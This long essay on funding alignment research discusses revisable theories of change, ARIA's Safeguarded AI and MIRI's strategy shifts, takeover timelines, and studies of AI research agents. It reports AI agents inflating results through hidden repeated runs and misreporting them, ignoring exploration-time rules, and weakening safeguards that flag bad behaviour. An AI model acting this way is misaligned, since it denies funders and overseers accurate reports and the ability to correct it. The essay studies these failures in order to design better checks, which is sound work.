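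Valters points out that donors usually ask grantees whether they acted as they said they would. He would rather donors ask whether grantees acted as effectively as possible, and hold them accountable for what they learned and how they adapted. That is a better question, but a grantee who writes well can answer it convincingly without having learned anything. It is harder to embellish a dated prediction and its result than an account of what was learned.

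A grantee who changes her theory of change still owes the funder a full account of the money. Patton describes how the Blandin Foundation in Minnesota separates accountability into three levels, which cover the management of money and staff, the effects of programmes, and learning and adaptation. Alignment funders can check very little about the effects of programmes, so they depend heavily on accountability for learning and adaptation.

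The budget has to be able to change as well. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, DFID approved a programme to raise the incomes of the poor by several possible routes, and expected the mix of activities to change as staff learned more. Valters reports that the need to show value for money still pushed staff towards spending on tasks fixed in advance. A DFID programme in Nigeria, by contrast, went through at least a dozen versions of its logframe, a tool that critics blame for rigid plans. An alignment fund could let grantees move up to perhaps a fifth of the grant between steps without asking permission, and discuss larger changes at the review.

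Reviews need not take long. Asia Foundation staff met regularly to list major events, decisions, successes and obstacles, then used the list to reconsider their theory of change. Valters also suggests keeping short programme diaries. For a researcher working alone, a page of dated notes and an hour's call with someone outside the project would serve much the same purpose. The outsider matters because people become attached to their own account of how their work helps. When Valters and his colleagues acted as outside critics, some of the foundation's staff were reluctant to change theories that were already in funding documents.

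### Do adaptive programmes do better?

Very few studies have compared programmes that revise their theories with programmes that do not. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory based evaluation in practice*, looked at six published evaluations presented as tests of a programme's theory. The evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory, but at least one evaluation found that part of a programme was unnecessary, which can save a funder money. Several years later Rogers, in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that the approach had become common but that people often used it simplistically.

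Research on adaptive aid programmes consists mostly of case studies, which seldom describe programmes that adapted constantly and achieved nothing. In *What Does the Evidence Tell Us about 'Thinking and Working Politically' in Development Assistance?* (2019), Niheer Dasandi and colleagues reviewed the evidence for a closely related approach, in which aid workers adapt to local politics. They found that the evidence came from a small number of success stories, many of them written by people involved in the programmes.

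Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) uses a much larger sample of over 14,000 aid projects from nine agencies. In unpredictable places, agencies that gave field staff more freedom did better than tightly controlled ones. Tight control worked well where managers could easily measure the right thing, as in building a road. Alignment research is much more like the unpredictable places. But Honig measured freedom to use judgement, which staff can have without writing down a theory, and he relied on the agencies' own ratings of their projects. The agencies also differ in other ways that might explain the result.

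The best direct evidence comes from business. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), by Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. Half also learned to treat their business idea as a theory, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. Over about a year, this half earned more revenue and was more likely to switch to a different idea.

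A larger study in 2024 combined four trials covering 759 firms. Founders who had learned the method were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, rather than none or many. This offers some reassurance to funders who fear that allowing revision will lead to endless revision.

Founders find out fairly soon whether customers will pay, but alignment researchers never get an equivalent answer about risk. The trials therefore support using the method for the early steps of a theory of change, where a test can produce a clear result, but provide little evidence about the later ones. An alignment fund with several hundred grantees could run a similar trial by teaching the method to a random half and measuring how soon each half gave up on ideas that had stopped working.

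## What happened when alignment programmes revised their theories of change?

Nobody has run such a trial on alignment research, but two groups have published their plans from before and after a major revision. One is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. The other is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

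### Safeguarded AI's plan in 2024

Safeguarded AI has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its first director, Dalrymple (2024), set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*, which aimed to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. Before an AI system took over part of a power grid, for example, experts would build a mathematical model of the grid, with AI's help, and define what counts as harm. Another AI would then have to prove that the chance of harm was below an agreed limit, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. The proof would cover every situation the model allows, whereas ordinary safety tests can try only some of those a system might meet.

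His thesis amounts to a chain of five steps. ARIA had revised four of them by May 2026.

| Step in 2024 | The doubt it had to overcome | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools for writing down what "safe" means in a real system | Nobody can specify this formally | Kept, with more money |
| Train AI that provably meets the specification | It would not be competitive | Dropped |
| Get an organisation to use it, in energy or medicine for example | The economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | Moved to cybersecurity first |
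| Persuade scientists worldwide that the approach is workable | It would take too long or earn too little | No longer expected in time |
| Leading AI powers agree to use the most advanced AI only inside such safeguards | Someone would gain by breaking away | Replaced by making society more resilient |

Dalrymple's fourth step required the approach to make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and to earn more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime. In his simplified game-theory model, each power could then be willing to keep to the agreement as long as the others did. He called this his "most aspirational theory of change" and thought any one of the three technical steps would be valuable even if the rest failed.

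### Cancelling an £18 million award

ARIA planned to pay one new nonprofit £18 million to carry out the second step, and it split the competition into two phases. In its April 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned that it might fund none of the proposals.

The June call for the second phase, again titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), was open to everyone. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages, of which up to 40 could cover how they would govern, finance and secure the new organisation. They also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on their winning. The deadline was 1 October, and ARIA planned to notify applicants on 17 November.

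ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought that general models would soon have much of the capability the new organisation was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised they could, but he agreed, and ARIA's chief executive did too on a call soon afterwards.

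This puts the decision near the October deadline, about 20 months after the first thesis, although ARIA has not given an exact date. The decision involved four people and two conversations.

#### An assumption about everybody else

The second step had become less valuable because other people would probably do the work anyway, although nobody had shown that the step would fail. A theory of change can easily leave out the assumption that nobody else will do the work, since it concerns what happens without the project. ARIA does have a general rule that a programme should pursue something unlikely to happen without ARIA.

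The value of such an award depends on how far ahead of everyone else it puts the programme:

value = yearly benefit of having the capability × years until others would have had it

Suppose the award costs £18 million, the capability is worth £12 million a year, and the funded team would deliver it at the end of 2027. If general models would catch up at the end of 2030, the award is worth £36 million. If they would catch up in the middle of 2028, it is worth only £6 million. The break-even date is the middle of 2029. These figures are invented, but a funder could put a break-even date in the call for proposals so that applicants know what would cancel the award.

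ARIA had asked for the evidence it needed by requiring each applicant to measure how well existing AI tools performed on the programme's research goals, and to predict how much general AI progress would improve that performance by the end of 2027. METR's measurements are less direct evidence because they mostly cover software tasks, which differ from proving that a controller will keep a power grid stable.

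Waiting for the planned decision would have taken less than seven weeks, and "more likely than not" leaves a fair chance that one proposal would have been good enough. But if general models were going to catch up too soon for even an excellent team to be worthwhile, no proposal could have changed the decision. Stopping also spared the applicants a round of interviews.

#### What applicants lost

ARIA paid the first-phase teams for their time. If it funded all five, they received an average of £200,000 each and put in up to about three years of work between them. Teams that entered only the second phase received no such grant, though they had to find backers and draft a constitution for an organisation that was never created. ARIA does not appear to have published how many teams this affected, or any of the proposals, which could have been useful to other funders.

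The cancellation also ended the plan for the organisation. Dalrymple had warned in 2024 that success in the second step would make AI easier to misuse, so he wanted the work done in a secure environment and overseen by a board with a public-interest mission. ARIA now relies on general models from companies that don't have to meet those conditions.

### The thesis of May 2026

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses of the gatekeeper in physical systems. ARIA explained that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This reason is clear, but Dalrymple had not listed that hypothesis among the conditions in his theory of change, although one condition was similar. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that existing projects could run to their scheduled end and that a few might get extensions. One team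 had already interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme. His successor, Ammann, who had helped to run it from the beginning, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May. Ammann moved the £18 million to the tools, which are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. The first use is cybersecurity. Ammann hopes that people will adopt the verified systems, that others will build on the free tools, and that both will change what engineers and governments believe is possible. This last aim retains part of the old plan to win over the world's scientists.

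Ammann gave up on timely international agreement because it had become less likely. She refers readers to the November interview for the reasons, but the interview is about AI progress and does not mention international agreement. In the 2024 model, faster progress could make an agreement harder to sustain because each party would give up more by holding back. ARIA may have had this in mind, but it has not published the argument, so the link that mattered most for reducing catastrophic risk is also the one with the least public explanation.

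The new plan depends more on AI companies. Dalrymple expects them to train models on problems made with the free tools, which would make the models better at proofs and the tools more useful. This is plausible because a proof checker is much harder for a model to fool than an ordinary software test, but the companies have to want to do it.

### MIRI's 2017 research directions

MIRI first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI (2024). It has changed its strategy several times since.

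In 2017 MIRI started some "very preliminary and exploratory" research that it would keep private until at least the end of the year. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it scheduled a review for that autumn to decide how much more work to put into this research. It does not appear to have published criteria for the review or a result, but at the end of the year it announced plans to hire about ten more research staff.

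MIRI already had a good way of recording its expectations. Each year a senior researcher predicted progress in several areas on a scale from 1 to 5, and scored the outcome later. For 2017, the researcher predicted a 1 for research on how an AI could trust a more capable successor, and later scored it a 4. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) even pointed out that a change of categories had made the earlier predictions look more accurate than they were. But the predictions left out any research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, so they didn't cover the new directions, which became MIRI's largest project.

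The fullest public account is *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), published in November 2018 by MIRI's executive director. Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. He wanted a foundation for AI that people could understand and align from the start. He judged results by "deconfusion", or how far they helped researchers think about a subject without talking nonsense. He had few concrete demonstrations to offer, so outsiders would have to take much of this on trust. He said MIRI had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list them. He told potential recruits that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

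In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private by default. He argued that researchers could think more freely that way, and that some insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He expected substantial drawbacks, including that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

#### Steady progress without results

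A year later, MIRI (2019) told donors that progress had been slower than expected but steady. Soares felt less confused each week and expected exciting results on the core problems "reasonably soon". MIRI asked for $1 million and planned to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021.

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that several donors either disagreed with MIRI's nondisclosure policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other causes. The review also lists other possible reasons, such as lower cryptocurrency prices, so we can't tell how much the policy cost MIRI in donations.

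Feeling less confused is weak evidence that a research direction is sound, because researchers on a doomed project often feel that way too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a direction has an even chance of being sound. Researchers report steady progress 95 percent of the time if it is sound and 80 percent if it isn't, and they get an exciting result within two years 60 percent of the time if it is sound and 5 percent if it isn't. A report of steady progress raises the chance that the direction is sound from 50 to 54 percent. Two years without an exciting result then lower it to 33 percent. Soares could reasonably have replied that this kind of research often goes years between large results. But he could have given the same reply in 2021 or 2025, and "reasonably soon" doesn't set a deadline.

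### "Largely failed"

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive fairly soon and, at their rate of progress, the work would not be ready.

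The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. Many of the researchers had moved to quieter places to live and work together, and MIRI found they were testing their most important disagreements more often and changing direction more often as a result. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest such change.

Some MIRI staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others began exploring alternatives. MIRI had hired eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, and a ninth was due to start ten months before the announcement. What its leaders told staff before then is not public. MIRI gave donors a clear statement, which its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) repeated to subscribers. The institute had received about $6.4 million that year, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a fundraiser until it had firmer plans.

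The announcement was unusually candid, especially as hardly anyone outside MIRI could have shown that the research was failing. But because the research was secret, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and a funder considering a new proposal to rebuild AI's foundations can learn very little from MIRI's attempt except that it was slow. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, published its disappointing test of sparse autoencoders in enough detail for others to argue about the cause.

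### From research to public communication

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting smaller research projects and debating with other alignment researchers. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022. When it resumed, Harlan (2024) wrote in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the top priority was now public communication and policy.

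MIRI had made this change during 2023 and explained it the following January. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently it had thought such an agreement less likely than a technical solution, but it changed its mind for two reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which left less time for research. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

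A dissenting note in MIRI's January statement argued that research was still the institute's greater strength, and that MIRI should produce technical evidence for regulators and company leaders instead of relying on philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

### What prompted each change, and who paid for it?

| | Safeguarded AI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for stopping | General AI improved faster than expected | Its own research progressed too slowly |
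| Time from first plan to stopping | About 20 months | More than three and a half years |
| Further time until it published a new plan | About seven months | About three years |
| Money already spent | Up to £1 million of a planned £19 million | Most of the cost, over more than three years |
| Who lost most | Applicants | Staff and donors |
| What outsiders can check | Both plans and the calls, but not the proposals | The announcements, but little of the research |

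ARIA moved quickly largely because it had not yet awarded the £18 million and it let existing projects continue, so nobody lost a grant. MIRI, by contrast, had salaries to pay, and its leaders were giving up their own ideas. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019 and more than $7.4 million in 2020 on all its work, but it has not published how much went to the 2017 directions.

ARIA stopped because of outside events, before it had used the criteria set for its scheduled gate. The gate still helped indirectly, because splitting the award into phases let ARIA stop cheaply and the approaching deadline prompted the conversation about stopping. MIRI's scheduled review in 2017 apparently let the research continue and grow. In 2020 its leaders stopped the work on their own judgement, without any published test. MIRI's turn to policy in 2023, by contrast, followed outside events.

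Both organisations were therefore able to revise a theory of change without having said what would count against it, which makes it hard to tell whether they revised it at the right time. If MIRI had promised a particular result by December 2019, it might have stopped a year earlier, or it might have produced a minor result to meet the promise.

### Has anyone tested the new plans?

ARIA has set up a good test of one part of its new plan. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. If the attackers often get in, the proofs must have rested on poor assumptions. By December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first call for this work, so there were no results.

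ARIA should also test its reason for cancelling the £18 million award. It could give today's general models the tasks it had planned for the new organisation and publish the results. If general models still do badly on those tasks at the end of 2027, ARIA will have cancelled the award too early. The 2026 thesis lists several uncertainties, including whether AI models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030, but it doesn't specify any result that would make ARIA change course again.

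MIRI's new plan is harder to test. Governments have not agreed to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but MIRI said from the start that its policy work was very unlikely to succeed and only seemed better than the alternatives. Donors would therefore learn little from a failure about whether MIRI was right to switch. A useful test would look at an earlier step, such as whether officials who meet MIRI's staff go on to support the legal and technical means of shutting down a dangerous AI project. MIRI regards establishing those means as the best policy goal if a full halt is not achievable.

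Donors should not expect such a test to come with every activity. In an exchange about its fundraising, MIRI (2025) defended its freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying every one. It did not want to limit itself to short, easily explained chains of cause and effect. This argument applies the reasoning for undirected work to politics, and accepting it means trusting MIRI's judgement about when to stop. Donors could reasonably ask for a dated prediction about the strategy as a whole, scored in public as MIRI once scored its research.

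## Do short timelines and AI research agents change the right amount of exploration?

ARIA and MIRI both changed course partly because AI was improving faster than they had expected. People with short timelines expect dangerously capable AI within a few years. Short timelines seem to favour existing research agendas, because a discovery made this year has fewer years in which to be useful. In the earlier example, a new agenda with a 10 percent chance of working needed a horizon of at least three periods, and one with a 2 percent chance needed thirteen. If a period is a year and dangerous systems are three years away, the fund should not fund the second agenda.

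That example also overstates the case for exploration, because it assumes that a successful agenda is useful as soon as the trial ends. In practice, other researchers have to learn a new method and AI companies have to adopt it. Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of comparable scientists. With three years left, a fund that offered the same freedom would pay for the slow start without getting the benefit.

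### How short is short?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and people are powerless to stop them. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), he put the risk at 10 percent within one year and nearly 50 percent within three if AI labs take no proactive steps.

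A funder can work out its planning horizon from these numbers. For the cumulative risk to rise from 10 percent after one year to 50 percent after three, the annual risk must average about 25 percent in the second and third years. If it stays at 25 percent a year after that, and a takeover ends the value of all research, the fund can expect about 4.5 more useful years. That is enough to justify trying the agenda with a 10 percent chance, but far too few for the one with a 2 percent chance. So even a warning as stark as Christiano's is a much stronger argument against long shots than against exploration in general.

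Not everyone expects dangerous systems so soon. Suppose another forecaster expects them in 2050, 24 years away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure, so forecasters may not resolve a disagreement like this soon.

A funder who can't decide between the two views should weigh both rather than plan only for the shorter one. In the example, the gain from a trial rises linearly with the number of periods left, so only the average number matters. If 4.5 years and 24 years are equally likely, the average is about 14 years, which is just long enough to justify trying the 2 percent agenda.

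Someone with short timelines can reasonably reply that if little time is left, there will be less alignment research in total, so each year of it probably matters more. The 2 percent agenda stops being worthwhile if a year of research is worth more than about 1.5 times as much in the short case as in the long one. That ratio is modest, and many people in the field would put it much higher.

### Will the known agendas be enough?

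If the fund has three years and no current research would control the systems that exist by then, more work on known agendas would achieve little, even though time is short. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

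The word "single" matters because two unrelated approaches with a 45 percent chance each would give a 70 percent chance that at least one works. If they share a weakness, that chance could be little better than 45 percent.

How much a fund should explore then depends heavily on how confident it is in the known agendas. Suppose a tenth of the field's money would fund ten unrelated new ideas, each with a 1 percent chance of being enough on its own. Suppose also that moving the money lowers by one percentage point the chance that the known agendas are enough.

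| Chance that known agendas suffice | Total chance with no exploration | Total chance with a tenth on new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 95% | 95% | 94.6% |

The numbers are invented and depend on the assumption that a new idea could be ready in time. But two funders with the same timeline could reasonably disagree about exploration if only one trusts today's methods.

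Another reply to the argument from short timelines is that exploration is worth more when conditions keep changing. New AI models can undermine a method that worked on older ones, as happened when models began to do more of their thinking without writing it down. A reserve for exploration, which makes sense only at the start in the simple model, might then make sense every year.

This reply is only partly right, because the same shifts can make a newly discovered agenda obsolete. Suppose every agenda has the same yearly chance of becoming useless. The agenda with a 10 percent chance of working is then worth a one-year trial only if that yearly chance is below about 44 percent, even with an unlimited horizon. Such shifts favour exploration when they threaten the known agendas more than the new ones. Otherwise they mainly favour shorter trials.

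According to Patel, Christiano himself hopes that AI systems will find the solution while AI progress is accelerating. If they do, a human exploratory project started today is worth only the head start it provides. ARIA reached a similar conclusion when it cancelled its £18 million award. The weight this argument deserves depends on how good AI systems are at research.

### What AI agents can do in a trial

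AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, already do a lot of work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Research tasks handed to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
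| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to AI, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the $80,000 for the uncertainty project would last 33 days. Each experiment may be getting cheaper, but researchers respond by running many more of them. Somebody with a small grant can't afford to work the way OpenAI's staff do.

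Writing code is only part of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and gave each participant 40 hours on one advanced chip. Participants described experiments in words and a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill made no difference. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

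Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard's scores with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This kind of efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions by how original they were. Some adjusted a known recipe, and others combined or modified published methods. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

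The tasks were also easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect. Alignment researchers rarely have a scoring rule. The agents also did not choose which problem to work on, and that choice is most of what an exploration budget pays for.

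#### Attempts at whole projects

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could invent a new way of improving a trained model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method made no useful difference.

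Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and they wrote in their own records that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but didn't fully match it.

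This was one task, and the standard was hard to meet. Epoch compared the agents with a human project that had succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams would have found anything comparable in the same 3,000 hours. The false reporting is more worrying for a funder than the low score, because a funder of exploration expects most trials to fail and needs to know when they do.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to work on them. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a tiny sample. But the team also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found that the agents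 explored badly. The agents proposed directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, so a funder who wants to limit an agent's exploration time will need software that enforces the limit.

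### Who checks the results?

Owen and Bye argue that if people have to check all of an agent's research carefully, much of the benefit disappears. In *TasteVal*, an agent's attempt costs $282, so $80,000 pays for 283 attempts, compared with eight by human experts. If an expert spent one day checking each of the agent's attempts, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for salaries, each attempt would cost $1,234 and the same money would pay for only 64. Making the agents ten times cheaper would raise that number to 81, and making them free would raise it to 84.

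According to Amdahl's law in computer science, speeding up one part of a process achieves little once another part takes most of the time. Kirgis and colleagues apply this law to the automation of AI research as a whole.

A fund that skips the checks will learn much less from each trial. In the noisy trial described earlier, a useful agenda gave a good-looking result 80 percent of the time and a useless one 20 percent. If an agent secretly runs the trial three times and reports only the best result, those figures become 99 and 49 percent. A useful agenda is then only about twice as likely as a useless one to give a good-looking result. That is below the ratio of 2.25 needed to justify changing agendas, so the trial can no longer inform that decision.

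Scientists in other fields are already running into a similar shortage. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American researchers, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. They also reported spending a lot of time verifying AI output and leaning towards safer questions, which is a reason to protect some money for riskier ones.

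The backlog is weaker evidence about alignment research than about biology. Part of the delay in biology comes from physical experiments, which AI does less to speed up, whereas most alignment experiments run on computers. An alignment researcher may be able to test her hypotheses easily but have no one to check whether the agent has interpreted the results correctly.

AI might eventually do the checking too. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time, and the models did worse than that. According to a reply in an online discussion of TASTE, the researchers agreed more often than chance only after talking over their judgements. That should worry anyone who relies on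 one reviewer's first impression, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to the test setup can produce very different verdicts from the same models. Both studies concern ideas and proposals. Checking whether a finished experiment supports its conclusion may be easier to automate, especially if the checker can rerun the code.

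### What changes for each arrangement

Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues, and Codreanu and colleagues all argue that checking or some other slow step limits how much AI adds to research. Nobody appears to have published an argument about what this means for exploration budgets, gates or theories of change in alignment. The following steps are inferences from the models used earlier.

Suppose the fund from the earlier example has three years left. It still has an endless supply of new agendas, each with a 10 percent chance of working.

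| Length of each trial | Most trials worth running | Average share of time spent on trials | Chance of finding an agenda that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| Five weeks | 28 | 32% | 95% |
| Five weeks, then five weeks of checking | 13 | 50% | 75% |

Faster trials hardly change the share that the fund should spend on exploration, but they greatly increase what it gets for the money. This largely answers the argument from short timelines, because three years is a long horizon when a trial takes five weeks. Slow checking reduces the gain and raises the share the fund has to spend. The result depends on having 28 unrelated, equally promising ideas and on trials that AI can speed up. Much theoretical work meets neither condition.

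Falling costs are also a reason to postpone some trials. Suppose a trial would need half as much of the budget if the fund waited a year. For the agenda with a 2 percent chance, waiting saves 0.45 units and gives up an expected 0.08, so the fund should wait if it has the time. The fund should run the trial now for the agenda with a 10 percent chance, because waiting would save 0.25 units but give up an expected 0.4.

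As pilots get cheaper, staged review takes up a larger share of a fund's costs. If AI cuts the cost of a pilot from $80,000 to $8,000, $1.6 million pays for 200 pilots instead of 20. At two days of expert time per review, the fund then needs 400 reviewer-days instead of 40, or nearly two experts working full-time for a year. It should set aside money for these reviews before it funds the pilots.

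A fund could reasonably check every pilot that reports success and a random sample of those that report failure. Successes need more checking because nobody inflates a failure. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned good directions after bad tests, and a fund that never checked failures would lose those ideas without knowing it. The fund should also require a complete, automatic record of every run, which would expose hidden repeats like those Epoch found and costs almost nothing to keep.

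However, the agents may have access to the record. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whoever runs the gate should keep the record where the agents can't edit it.

**Revisable theories of change.** If agents can test the early steps of a plan in days, a researcher can revise it every month instead of every six months. She will also have many more chances to find a version that passes its tests by luck, so it becomes more important to write down predictions before testing. Agents can do some of this themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often recorded numerical predictions and stated what would make it stop an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the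 extra thinking may have made no difference.

AI research agents don't speed up the later steps of a plan. An agent can test over a weekend whether a model's internal signal tracks truth or rare words, but not whether an AI company will use the signal or whether it will persist in a model that nobody has trained yet. As the early steps get faster, a grantee can pass more tests without learning anything about either of those later questions, and a funder who counts passed tests will overestimate the plan's chance of success.
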